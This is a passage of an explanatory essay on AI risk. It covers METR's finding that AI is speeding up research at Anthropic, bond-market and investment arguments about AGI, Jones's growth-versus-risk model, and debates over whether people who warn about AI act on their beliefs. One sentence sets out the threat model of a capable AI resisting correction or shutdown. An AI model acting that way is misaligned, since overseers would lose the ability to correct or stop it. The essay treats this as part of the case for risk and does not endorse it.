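Better methods explain part of the change. Epoch AI noted that it came at about the time when companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. More detailed evidence about the causes comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which covers eleven weeks at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. METR interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment from Anthropic but had free use of its models.

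METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR thought that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to the tests than other companies'.

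*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that the speed-up in AI progress was not explained by faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models. METR tentatively guessed that help from AI accounted for about 80 percent of the speed-up. At first sight, this weakens the idea that money buys capability, because the extra progress did not come from training on more chips.

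But researchers also use chips to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, used a model in which better software comes from labour, whether human or AI, combined with the computing power available for experiments:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

In this model, if AI quadrupled the labour and the company bought no more chips for experiments, software would improve about 2.1 times as fast. If the company also doubled those chips, it would improve about 2.9 times as fast. Tadepalli pointed out that a company whose researchers have become faster has a strong incentive to buy them more computing power, since they would otherwise be waiting for results. After allowing for this, Tadepalli put AI's own share of the speed-up below half. The AI labour also runs on chips, so on either account Anthropic needs a lot of hardware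 to keep up this pace.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, used similar reasoning to estimate how much AI must be helping. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) starts from the fact that a model's abilities depend on both training compute and the efficiency of the methods. If training compute grows no faster than before, methods have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. If labour and experiments matter equally in finding better methods, research speed grows with the square root of labour, so a two- to threefold speedup takes four to nine times as much labour. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra guessed that the figure by now was about ten. Anthropic's staff had informally put it at about twelve.

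If faster research leads to better AI, which speeds up research again, the pace could keep rising. Cotra wrote that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) noted that METR had found no clear bottleneck that would stop this, and that events were running several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

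A less dramatic explanation is that Anthropic may have got the benefit of large-scale training for reasoning a year later than OpenAI did. After METR's assessment appeared, the blogger nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread of short posts, that OpenAI's models had gone through a similar doubling of pace in 2024, when AI agents were too weak to have caused it. Anthropic's models did not speed up then. If this explanation is right, the gain was a one-off, and there is less reason to expect it to compound.

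Outsiders can't easily decide between these explanations, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Either way, a company that spends heavily is getting much more capable models for its money, and Owen should take that more seriously than the size of anyone's budget. He should also expect money to matter more if AI does more of the research, because a company can hire good researchers only so fast but could then buy more chips to do some of their work.

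### What the bond market expects

People who judge the prospects of AGI by company spending should also look at interest rates. In a 2023 forum post, *AGI and the EMH*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that long-term real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates would be high if investors expected transformative AI soon. EMH stands for the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that prices already reflect what investors know.

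The argument works for good and bad outcomes alike. People who expect to be enormously rich in a few years have little reason to save today, and neither do people who expect to be dead. As Chow and colleagues explain, either belief reduces the supply of savings, so borrowers have to offer a higher rate. A simple version of the formula that economists use is:

r ≈ ρ + δ + γg

Here *r* is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, δ is the yearly chance of extinction, *g* is the expected growth of consumption, and γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. With made-up but ordinary figures of 1 percent for impatience, 2 percent for growth, no risk of extinction and γ equal to 1, the interest rate is 3 percent. It would be 11 percent if everyone came to expect either 10 percent growth, or an 8 percent yearly chance of extinction with growth still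 at 2 percent.

When the post appeared in January 2023, real interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. The post concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely for decades or the markets were badly wrong. It used interest rates instead of share prices, with good reason. AGI might raise companies' profits, but a higher interest rate would make distant profits worth less today, and extinction would make shares worthless.

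Rates have since moved in the direction believers in AGI would expect. The Bank of England said in November 2026 that government bond yields were near two-decade highs in several advanced economies. Those yields include compensation for inflation, so they are not real rates, but the Bank also thought that AI investment might be raising real rates worldwide. Its explanation was an ordinary one, that companies need a lot of capital for their data centres. The Bank attributed the rise in British yields mainly to higher energy prices and resilient growth, and pointed to fiscal and political uncertainty in France. Yields were also this high in the mid-2000s, when hardly any investors were thinking about AGI. None of this suggests that bond investors now expect AI to bring abundance or extinction.

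Critics of the argument doubt that bond prices could reveal such a belief. *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI* argues that nobody can expect to get rich by betting on the end of the world. In the discussion of a companion post, *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines*, a critic added that traders are paid to work out which companies will do well, but nobody is paid to work out whether the chance of the world ending is 1 percent or 10 percent. This weakens both the argument from bonds and any comfort Ruth might take from calm markets.

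A simpler reply is that modest probabilities would barely affect interest rates. Ruth's 10 percent chance of catastrophe, spread over twenty years, comes to about half a percent a year. If every investor agreed with her, the formula would add only half a point to the interest rate. Owen's 14 percent chance of AGI, with growth of 10 percent if it comes, would add about one point. Energy prices or a budget crisis can easily move yields by that much. So low real rates are decent evidence that investors aren't confident of AGI soon, but they are little evidence for or against a risk of one in ten.

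### Haste, and who bears the harm

Investment is better evidence of haste. A company that has borrowed to fill a data centre with expensive chips loses money every month it delays sales to run extra tests. Competition can also shorten testing. Two companies may both prefer that everyone spend six more months on tests, but if each expects the other to release its model first and take the customers, both may cut the tests short, even if their managers are worried.

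Anthropic redacted material from METR's assessment because it "could accelerate other AI developers". While seeking money from prospective shareholders, the company also told them in a filing that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI, as Cotra reported. In an amended filing of 10 November, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold. Few companies warn prospective shareholders that their product may be speeding up its own development.

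Investors keep the profit from AI and bear only a small part of the harm it might do, so they might fund it even if they thought it dangerous. This weakens the sceptical argument that investors must think AI safe because they are careful with their money and would rather not die.

Suppose a project would earn its ten million shareholders $1 trillion but has a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing everyone. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) reports that American policymakers value a life at roughly $10 million. At that value, the shareholders' expected loss from their own deaths is 0.001 × 10 million × $10 million, or $100 billion, far less than the profit. The expected loss to all 8 billion people is $80 trillion. This leaves out customers' gains, and an American figure is high for the world as a whole, but no plausible correction would make the gains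 exceed the loss. The shareholders would want to go ahead so long as they thought the risk was below about 1 percent.

If each company were deciding alone, heavy investment might at least show that investors put the risk below 1 percent. When companies compete, it doesn't show even that. Suppose the shareholders put the risk at 10 percent but believe that rivals will build the same system anyway, so that pulling out would lower it only to 9.9 percent. Their own project then adds just one chance in a thousand, the same as before, so they go ahead. Every other company can reason the same way, so all of them may invest heavily in a system that they consider ten times too dangerous to build if no one else were building it.

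### Why the danger needs its own argument

To see what the spending leaves open, Owen can split his estimate of a catastrophe from AGI in the next ten years into two parts:

P(catastrophe) = P(AGI) × P(catastrophe | AGI)

If he thinks AGI would have a 20 percent chance of leading to catastrophe, his overall estimate starts at 2 percent. It rises to about 3 percent if the spending brings his estimate of the chance of AGI to 14 percent, and to about 6 percent if it brings it to 31. That increase comes entirely from the higher chance of AGI. Someone who thinks AGI would be perfectly safe will still put the overall risk at zero, however much companies invest. Haste could raise the chance that AGI leads to catastrophe a little, if rushed companies test less, but only for someone who already thinks there are dangers that tests could find.

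People have also invested heavily in technologies that nobody expected to wipe out humanity, such as mobile phone networks. The usual case for treating AI differently is that developers can't yet reliably give an AI system the goals they intend, and that a very capable system with the wrong goals might resist correction because it couldn't achieve those goals if people switched it off. The strength of that case depends on how models behave in tests and in use, and on how well people can control them. Financial regulators now follow this evidence too. The Bank of England said in its November report that recent incidents had illustrated how hard it is to align and control AI agents.

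Fast progress and low risk can also go together, at least for a time. METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on the same day as its findings about Anthropic's pace. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but also thought that those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. It assessed how fast the models were improving separately from how dangerous they were, and found the speed more worrying.

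### How much danger growth could justify

Even someone who is sure that AI is near and dangerous might want the investment to continue, because it could also make people far richer. The Stanford economist Charles Jones models this choice in *The AI Dilemma* (2024). In his model, a society decides how long to use advanced AI. Each year of use raises consumption by 10 percent and carries a 1 percent chance of killing everyone.

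The answer depends on how much people value staying alive compared with getting richer. Americans today value a year of life at about six times what they consume in a year, which Jones works out from a value of about $250,000 for a year of life and consumption of about $40,000. As people grow richer, an extra dollar means less to them and an extra year of life is worth more dollars. They should keep using the AI until

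value of a year of life / yearly consumption = g / δ

Here *g* is again the growth rate and δ is the yearly chance of extinction. With growth of 10 percent and a risk of 1 percent, the right-hand side is 10, so people should continue until a year of life is worth ten times their consumption instead of six. How long that takes depends on γ, which now also measures how averse they are to risk. The results below come from the earlier working paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023).

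| Risk aversion (γ) | Years of AI-driven growth | Rise in consumption | Chance of extinction accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic utility) | 40 | 55-fold | 33 percent |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57 percent | 4 percent |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27 percent | 2 percent |

With logarithmic utility, each doubling of consumption is worth as much as the one before, so people keep wanting more growth. In *What point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise*, an article from the Stanford research institute SIEPR, Jones said he was surprised that they would accept "a one-in-three chance of killing everyone". People with a γ of 2 or 3 soon have most of what money can give them, so they stop much earlier. At a higher risk of 2 percent a year, the right-hand side falls to 5, already below 6, so all three groups should switch the AI off at once.

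For the more cautious groups, even limitless wealth would not justify a large gamble. In Jones's formula with a γ of 2, life today has a value of 6, and infinite consumption would raise it only to 7. Such people should therefore refuse any one-off risk above one in seven, however much wealth AI might bring. With a γ of 3, the limit is about one in thirteen, so they would reject Ruth's 10 percent. Jones also notes that someone living in poverty has more reason to gamble on growth than someone who is already comfortable, which may be relevant when well-paid people in rich countries argue for stopping.

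AI could also make people live longer, which would change how much risk is worth accepting. A cautious person may have little use for more money but still value extra years, and can weigh those years directly against the years they might lose. Someone with 40 years left could have 80 if AI cured the main diseases. Even with a 40 percent chance that AI would kill them immediately, they could expect 48 years on average. Jones finds that gains of this kind can make large risks acceptable even to people with a γ of 2 or more.

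Jones did not try to estimate the real risk, and called his figures of 1 and 2 percent "completely made up". The model is about how much risk society should accept if it counts everyone's life and everyone's gains, so it doesn't justify the choices of companies that count mainly their own. One reader of a forum post about it, *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x-risk vs growth*, objected that the model leaves out the main arguments against extinction and so makes gambling look far too attractive. In the simple version, population size cancels out, because a larger population has proportionally more to lose and more to gain. Someone who thinks the end of humanity would be worse than the sum of the deaths would accept less risk than Jones's figures allow.

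## The view that people who say they believe it do not

Jones's model assumes that people act on the risks they believe in. Some critics doubt that this is true of the people who warn about AI. They argue that someone who expected a catastrophe within years would live differently, perhaps by spending their savings or leaving their job, but that the people who say they expect one live much like everyone else. The critics conclude that these people either don't believe what they say or hold the belief idly, meaning that they would agree with it if asked but never act on it.

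The blogger Matt Ball (2026), in *No one truly believes in God ... or the Singularity*, argues that forecasters who say AI will make people obsolete or kill them within a few years do not truly believe it. He writes that "none" of them have changed their lives, and compares them to Western believers in God. He says that if he truly believed death would bring endless ecstasy, he would look forward to dying. Two years earlier, in Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse*, the philosopher and historian Émile Torres made the harsher charge that the people who warn about AGI have done more than anyone else to hasten it.

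Ball's "none" is too strong. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, saying that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risk. But most people who share the worry have done nothing so drastic. Ruth, for example, still pays into her pension, and Ball could fairly ask her why.

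### Saving for a future that may not come

Suppose Ruth can put $1,000 into a fund that will double it, after inflation, in 20 years. To be cautious, she doubles her estimate of the risk and assumes a 20 percent chance that a catastrophe makes the money worthless before then. The expected value of her savings falls by a fifth, from $2,000 to $1,600. Annual fees of about 1.1 percent would reduce it by the same amount. Many people pay fees like that, and few stop saving because of them.

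Felix, who puts the chance at 90 percent, would expect only $200 back. For him the risk is like an 11 percent annual fee, so he would do better to spend most of the money now.

Expected dollars are a crude measure, because people value money more when they have little of it. Suppose each of them has $100,000 to divide between the next 20 years and the 20 years after that. With logarithmic utility, as in the first row of Jones's table, and no other reason to prefer spending early, the share to put aside is

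share saved = (1 − p) / (2 − p)

where *p* is the chance that catastrophe comes before the second period.

| Chance of catastrophe within 20 years | Expected value of $1,000 saved | Amount to put aside out of $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $2,000 | $50,000 |
| 10 percent | $1,800 | $47,400 |
| 20 percent | $1,600 | $44,400 |
| 90 percent | $200 | $9,100 |

Nobody could tell from Ruth's bank statement whether she believed the risk was 20 percent or zero, because people's savings differ by much more than $5,600 for other reasons. Felix's statement should look unusual, though even he should keep some savings, because there is a one-in-ten chance that he will need them.

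An onlooker can treat Ruth's and Felix's saving as evidence of their sincerity, just as Ruth treated other people's alarm as evidence. Suppose that 90 percent of people who don't believe in the danger save normally, as do 85 percent of those who sincerely put the risk at 20 percent and 20 percent of those who sincerely put it at 90 percent. An onlooker who is 50 percent confident that Ruth sincerely puts it at 20 percent should drop to 49 percent on learning that she saves normally. If Felix, who puts it at 90 percent, also saves normally, the onlooker should drop from 50 percent to 18. These figures are invented, but the charge of insincerity is clearly much stronger against Felix.

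Mowshowitz made much the same distinction in *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried* (2023). He thinks it reasonable to check whether people who say the world will definitely end soon are acting on it, but that many normal choices still make sense for those who say it might end at some unknown date. He considers doom very likely, yet he advises worried readers to keep saving and to have children if they want them. He says that living as if there were no tomorrow is fun for perhaps a month. Savings would also be useful if a chance to help arose, and an American who needed them early could withdraw from a retirement account for a 10 percent penalty plus tax.

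He also mentions employees of the RAND Corporation, who planned American nuclear strategy during the Cold War and did not pay into their retirement accounts because they did not expect to live long enough to use them. They passed Ball's test, but the nuclear war they expected did not happen.

Failing to save for retirement isn't proof that someone fears AI either, since people who are optimistic about AI might also not save. Schrager (2026) reports in *Musk Is Wrong About AI and Retirement* that Elon Musk recently predicted AI would make everyone so rich within a decade or two that nobody would need to save for retirement.

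### Why believers can't simply bet on catastrophe

The economist Bryan Caplan thinks people should back their opinions with money. In a 2016 Econlib post, he wrote that he used to think people who bet were fools, and now thought "people who don't bet are knaves". A reader replied that someone can be confident in a belief and still hate losing money.

A more obvious problem with betting on the end of the world is that the winner would not be alive to collect. Caplan avoids this by paying first. In January 2017 he gave $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong and perhaps the best-known writer on the danger of AI. Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030 (Caplan, 2017). This year Caplan paid $250 to a second pessimist, Greg Colbourn, who will owe him $500 on the same date (Caplan, 2026, *Another End-of-the-World Bet*).

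A prepaid bet is a loan that the borrower need not repay if the world ends. Colbourn's is expensive because the debt doubles in under four years, which is more than 19 percent a year above inflation. Leaving interest aside, the terms are attractive only to someone who thinks catastrophe before 2030 is more likely than not. Ruth's 10 percent chance of catastrophe is spread over two decades, so she would put the chance by 2030 at about 2 percent and would expect to repay $490 for the $250 she received. She should refuse the bet whether or not she is sincere, so her refusal would not be evidence either way.

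Felix might do no better. If he could borrow $250 from a bank at 10 percent above inflation, he would repay $366 after four years, less than the $500 he would owe Caplan if he lost. And if he is honest enough to keep $500 in reserve in case he loses, he will have less to spend before 2030 than if he had not bet. Someone who accepts such terms probably wants to show that they mean what they say, or has an urgent use for the money.

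In Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), the economist and blogger Tyler Cowen tells people who are worried about AI to buy puts, contracts that pay out if share prices fall far enough by a set date. In his view, bets on falling prices are what "reveal your true soul". He had already answered one objection in *A funny feature of the AI doomster argument* (2024). Several believers had told him that the end would come as a complete surprise, so prices would not fall beforehand. Cowen replied that they were predicting that neither their own arguments nor anything that happened in the meantime would persuade investors.

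It's a good point against anyone who expects to win the public argument. But prices would have to fall before the believer's puts expire, and early enough to leave time to collect and spend the money. Suppose Ruth buys a one-year put every year for 20 years. Each would pay $5,000 in a crash, and costs $20 more than it is worth to someone who ignores AI. If investors would see half of the catastrophes in her 10 percent estimate coming in time, AI adds a 5 percent chance of collecting. That chance is worth $250 in all, less than the $400 extra she would have paid for the puts.

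The blog Strange Loop Canon examined Cowen's challenge and agreed, at least in part, with the people he had challenged. The blogger at first thought they were wrong, but concluded that someone who knows neither what will happen nor when has very little to bet on. They can still put time and reputation into persuading others.

Many believers do invest according to their views, which give them reason to buy. Matthew Yglesias, who writes the newsletter Slow Boring, replied to Cowen that the investment advice he had heard from people worried about AI safety was mostly optimistic, and that "Buy Nvidia" had paid off well. These believers expect AI to become enormously valuable before it becomes deadly, so betting against it too early could ruin them. Strange Loop Canon observed, though, that buying Nvidia is a bet on AI becoming powerful, which an investor who thought AI perfectly safe would also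 make. Mowshowitz adds that a worried person has a reason not to buy shares in AI companies that are short of money, since that could help them build faster.

### Loans and bets on earlier events

Taking out a loan is a more practical way to act on the belief, because borrowers get the money while they can still use it. One contributor to *Betting on bad futures*, an early LessWrong discussion, concluded that borrowing was the way to bet on the world ending soon. Caplan says he has never met a pessimist who claimed to be borrowing heavily to enjoy the final years, and thinks anyone who took the view seriously would borrow this way.

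Whether they should borrow depends again on how likely they think catastrophe is. Suppose a bank lends $10,000 for ten years at 8 percent, with about $21,600 due at the end. If Ruth's cautious 20 percent is spread evenly over 20 years, she has an 11 percent chance of never having to repay, and her expected repayment is $19,300. The loan is only slightly cheaper for her than it looks. Felix's expected repayment is only $6,800, less than he borrowed. He should be tempted, unless he fears the roughly one-in-three chance that he will survive to 2036 and be bankrupt. Mowshowitz advises against large debts, apart from a mortgage, for this reason. He notes that a person could be far too uncertain to borrow heavily and still have plenty of reason to spend their working life on the problem.

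People can also bet on events that both sides would survive. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan describes his bet with Karnofsky, who co-founded the funder now called Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if the world's output in any year up to 2044 is at least four times its 2024 level, or at most half of it. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. Karnofsky would expect to profit if he puts his chance of winning above one in six. Kling reports in *AI and the Economy* that the writer Freddie deBoer offered a shorter-term bet to the blogger Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*. DeBoer wagered that the American economy would stay "normal" until February 2029, on measures such as unemployment and wages.

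Bets like these are a much better test of whether someone expects AI to change the world than of whether they think it is dangerous, because Karnofsky would collect the same $5,000 from a boom as from a collapse.

### The charge that believers should turn to violence

Some critics take the argument from conduct much further, saying that if a person really thought a few companies were likely to kill everyone, almost anything that stopped those companies would be worth doing, including violence. Nearly all believers reject violence, which these critics take as proof that the belief isn't sincere.

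A few people have threatened or attempted violence. In April 2026 someone tried to firebomb the house of Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI. Prosecutors charged a Texas man with attempted murder and attempted arson, and he pleaded not guilty (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026, *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives*). Police found a manifesto that advocated killing the heads of AI companies and their investors.

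Believers can accept the danger and still have good reasons to condemn violence meant to slow AI. An attack would probably fail, because several companies in more than one country are building AI and would replace whoever they lost. It would also discredit people who are trying to win support for laws and treaties, just when politicians have started to listen. After Coxon resigned, Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", while Senator Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development. More basically, the people attacked have a right not to be killed, and under most moral views one person may not override that right because of a forecast.

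The forecast could also be wrong. Many people have been certain that the end was near, and a frightened person who has reached that conclusion alone is badly placed to check it. Nobody can undo a killing if the forecast turns out to be mistaken, whereas a campaigner can apologise and stop.

Torres notes that Yudkowsky has called for an international treaty to halt AGI research, and for countries to be willing to enforce it by bombing data centres. People can reasonably find that proposal reckless, but it is about how governments should enforce a law, and it doesn't support private attacks.

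### Whether incentives explain the alarm

Other critics look at what people gain by warning about AI. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, lists several incentives in *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a 2024 letter in The Batch. A company can use fear to persuade governments to regulate its competitors, including those that give their models away. It can impress investors by suggesting that a technology that could destroy the world must be worth a lot. It can also present itself as the safe alternative. Ng has watched people start with mild warnings, receive attention and praise, and become more alarmist. They then feel bound to stay consistent with what they have said.

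Two writers raised similar suspicions this autumn. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argues that talk of a choice between apocalypse and redemption draws attention away from data centres and AI weapons while executives get rich. The science writer Philip Ball (2026), in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, describes the extinction story as "imposed by the AI industry itself".

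Torres's own history counts against that last claim. The industry may now profit from the story, but it didn't invent it, because the worriers came first. Yudkowsky co-founded an annual conference on AGI, the Singularity Summit, in 2006. Two of DeepMind's founders spoke there in 2010, shortly before they started the company, and one of them approached the investor Peter Thiel there, who gave them $1.85 million.

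The warnings also make poor advertising. In *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen*, the economist Smith (2026) compares them to a salesman's pitch for a microwave that will paralyse its owner and might wipe out the human race. He thinks the fears are sincere, and points out that the company leaders who sound most worried have generally pushed harder for a pause than those who think the risk is lower. Even if the leaders are sincere, rewards may have made their warnings more forceful than they would otherwise have been.

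Ng concedes most of this. He says that any particular person's motives are hard to guess, and that arguments about the substance matter most. He is also open about his own commitment to open-source AI, which strict regulation could hurt. Incentives give Ruth a reason to discount companies' warnings and reassurances about AI and to rely more on people who gain nothing either way, but explaining a belief by its motive doesn't refute it.

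### Companies that warn and keep building

The argument from conduct is strongest against the AI companies. According to Smith, Altman once put the risk of extinction at about 2 percent and later called it "big enough to take seriously". Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has repeatedly given a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly". Lichtenberg reports that Evan Hubinger, who still leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 percent and says the company has no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems.

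Torres gives earlier examples. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, has called AGI by far the biggest risk of the century. He invested early in DeepMind and put $25 million into Anthropic's first big funding round. Musk signed a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause and announced his own AI company four months later. Torres asks why people so worried about a race would take part in it.

Tallinn and Musk need a reason for choosing to put money into building AI. Yudkowsky's case is different. Altman has written that Yudkowsky "got many of us interested in AGI" and was critical in the decision to start OpenAI. If so, Yudkowsky's warnings backfired, but that doesn't show he didn't mean them.

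The usual reason is that others would build it anyway, and less carefully. Smith says that people at Anthropic and OpenAI expect Musk or the Chinese Communist Party to build a superintelligence if they don't. (He also mentions a more selfish motive, the hope that AI will greatly extend their own lives.)

Whether beating a careless rival is a good reason to build advanced AI depends on how likely the rival is to build it and whether being beaten would stop the rival. Suppose a careful company's system would carry a 10 percent risk of catastrophe and a careless rival's 20 percent. If the rival is certain to build its system unless the careful company builds first, then building first halves the risk. If there is only a 40 percent chance that the rival would build, staying out leaves a risk of 8 percent, so the careful company increases the risk by building. If both build, and the two risks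 are independent, the total risk is 28 percent.

The last case looks closest to what has happened. People who had voiced fears about AGI founded OpenAI and later Anthropic, and each company added another competitor rather than replacing DeepMind or OpenAI. Torres thinks there would plausibly be no race without such people. That is hard to check, since other companies had the chips and researchers to start one later, but the founders' reasoning did help create the rivals they cite as their excuse.

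Newport, in *Dear AI Companies*, mocks the excuse by imagining Ford warning that its pickup trucks might burst into flames, then saying it could do nothing while "less cautious" car makers existed. The comparison isn't quite fair. Ford could protect its customers by recalling the trucks, whereas if Anthropic closed tomorrow, its former staff would still be in danger from everyone else's AI. But Newport is right that a company shouldn't talk as if it had no choices. It could accept some loss and slow its own work, or press for rules that bind everyone.

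The companies have made some effort to get limits imposed on the whole industry. Anthropic has spent money lobbying for regulation. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies, including Anthropic co-founders, signed a letter in July 2026 asking the American government to support tools for pacing AI development. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) reports that in September Amodei called for companies and countries to cooperate on pacing it. Someone who sincerely thought that stopping alone was useless would do this, but so might someone who wanted to look responsible while the money came in, because asking for limits does a company little harm until somebody imposes them. A company's response to a binding limit that would lose it customers will be a better guide to how strongly its leaders believe what they say.

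People's conduct is not a guide to whether their warnings are right. A doctor who warns patients about smoking but smokes may be insincere or addicted, but cigarettes are equally harmful either way. At most, conduct affects how much an expert's word is worth as evidence. If Owen decided that Anthropic's leaders didn't mean their warnings, he should discount those warnings, as Ruth would discount alarm that people pick up from one another, and keep the part of his estimate that came from tests of the models.

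## Holding the belief without fear, and motivation in safety work

Several people who take AI risk seriously think Ruth should keep her belief, let most of the fear go, and work from a more lasting motive, such as curiosity or plain determination. Like Valentine, they think fear is a bad state to work in, but they don't ask anyone to doubt the danger or to put off helping until they feel better. Their advice is the opposite of what critics who judge believers by their conduct expect, which is that a sincere believer would live as if in an emergency.

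People may give up out of fear, but they may also calmly decide that the chance of success is too small to make trying worthwhile. Philosophers have asked when it is rational to persevere at such odds, and their answers matter to Ruth as much as advice on staying calm.

### Four cases for calm

Spencer Greenberg, who founded the self-improvement website Clearer Thinking, makes the most practical case for rest. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, he likened Olympic athletes to people who want to help. An athlete who cared only about winning would still take days off, because training hard every day causes injuries.

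His interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez (2026), in *Spencer Greenberg on staying sane while trying to save the world*, gives his rough equation for what a person produces:

value produced = time × efficiency × importance

If Ruth went from 40 hours a week to 60, she would get more done only if her efficiency fell by less than a third. Even if it didn't fall, the extra hours would add less to her output than switching to work that mattered twice as much.

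Greenberg also advises people to read less news. He subscribes to a service that sends him one story a day, and he guesses that at least 97 percent of the time, someone who checks an alarming article learns of no new danger. A friend of his flies regularly but is still terrified of it. The friend checks the weather before every flight and cancels if it looks doubtful, so he learns only that flying is safe for people who check the weather. Rodriguez pointed out that flying is safe, whereas AI may not be. But reading every update doesn't make AI safer, so Ruth could pick two sources she trusts and read them on Fridays.

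Kaj Sotala, a Finnish writer on psychology and AI, has heard people worried about AI argue that feeling safe is a mistake because nobody is ever truly safe. He responds by comparing the feeling to the readiness levels of American army units. At the highest level, everyone is in a vehicle with the engine running. At the lowest, most of the unit can rest or do other work, and it needs an hour's notice to move. A commander might need the unit at any moment, but keeping it on full alert would burn fuel, exhaust the soldiers and stop all other work. Sotala argues that people can feel safe while still believing they might be harmed, because the feeling means only that the drawbacks of preparing to fight or run right now outweigh the benefits.

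Sotala notes that a 1 percent daily risk of attack would add up to a 97 percent risk over a year, so people who live with that much danger have good reason to feel unsafe. Spread evenly over twenty years, Ruth's 10 percent comes to about 1 in 70,000 a day, and Felix's 90 percent to about 1 in 3,000. Those daily figures don't make the total risk small, and the harm would be far worse than an assault. But Ruth can't run from this danger, any more than from Valentine's sinking house, and if everywhere on Earth counts as unsafe, she would never have a reason to stop feeling alarmed.

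Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded, is less concerned with whether a feeling is accurate. He imagines people carrying a "grim-o-meter" with seven or perhaps twelve settings and feeling obliged to match it to the state of the world. Such a dial can't track billions of lives, and matching it to the world would leave it stuck at the grimmest setting. He suggests that people set it by the work in front of them, becoming grimmer when a task gets hard and lightening up when they have time to rest. He sees nothing wrong with feeling cold resolve about the world and then enjoying a picnic.

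Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who has worked at Harvard and OpenAI, told anxious readers that they would be OK. A young reader who felt adrift was baffled to hear this from a professor with a well-paid job at an AI company, and compared him to someone on a hill telling a village on the beach that it would be fine as a tsunami came in. Barak agreed that he was comfortable and that young people now face much more uncertainty about work. But he thought he was almost as exposed to extinction as everyone else, standing at most on a two-inch mound of sand on the same beach.

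These writers would give Ruth different reasons to sleep on Sunday night. Sotala would tell her that she is right to feel safe tonight, and Soares would say the feeling doesn't have to be accurate if it helps her work on Monday. Greenberg would ask how much fear she wants. Only Barak's reassurance depends on the size of the risk, because it is a forecast. It fits Ruth's estimate, on which she will probably survive, but Felix puts the chance of catastrophe at 90 percent and would have to change his mind about AI to accept it. He could follow Greenberg, Sotala or Soares without changing his estimate.

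### Whether calm people have taken the danger in

An obvious objection, which Rodriguez raises in her summary, is that if the world is on fire, anyone who feels calm surely hasn't grasped the situation. During the interview, she said she was still drawn to the idea that constant fear is the correct response, because it is in proportion to the facts.

Greenberg answered with a thought experiment from David Burns, who helped to popularise cognitive behavioural therapy. It asks where you would set a magic dial that controlled how much fear you felt. Rodriguez saw at once that she would turn hers a long way down, though not to zero. Greenberg added that even grief comes and goes. A few days after losing someone they loved, a person may eat breakfast without thinking of the death and then be in tears by the afternoon. Nobody would take the calm breakfast as a sign that the person hadn't understood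 the death.

The objection is right about some people. Those who burst into tears at Salamon's questions had been calm because they hadn't thought about the danger properly. But an onlooker can't identify such people by how upset they look. It would be more useful to ask Ruth what she expects to happen, what evidence would change her mind and what she has done differently because of her belief. If her answers are specific, she has probably thought the danger through, no matter how well she sleeps.

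Greenberg recommends acceptance, which people easily mistake for giving up. His example is a patient who will probably die within a year but can improve the odds by doing everything right. A patient in denial may skip the treatment, and one who keeps protesting that this can't be happening will find that the thought keeps returning. Greenberg would have the patient admit that death is likely and still do everything possible to prevent it. He also thinks that anyone certain of doom is overconfident, and that even a small chance of avoiding it leaves something worth working on.

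However, a small chance of success can itself be discouraging. A patient who has accepted the odds still has to get up for a painful treatment that probably won't work.

### Acting as if the odds were better

In *Hope and Its Place in Mind* (2004), the philosopher Philip Pettit explains how hope could help. In a weak sense, people hope for anything they want and think possible but not certain, such as apple pie at dinner. Pettit is interested in a stronger kind, in which people act as if the thing will happen, or has a good chance of happening, because acting on their real estimate would make them lose heart.

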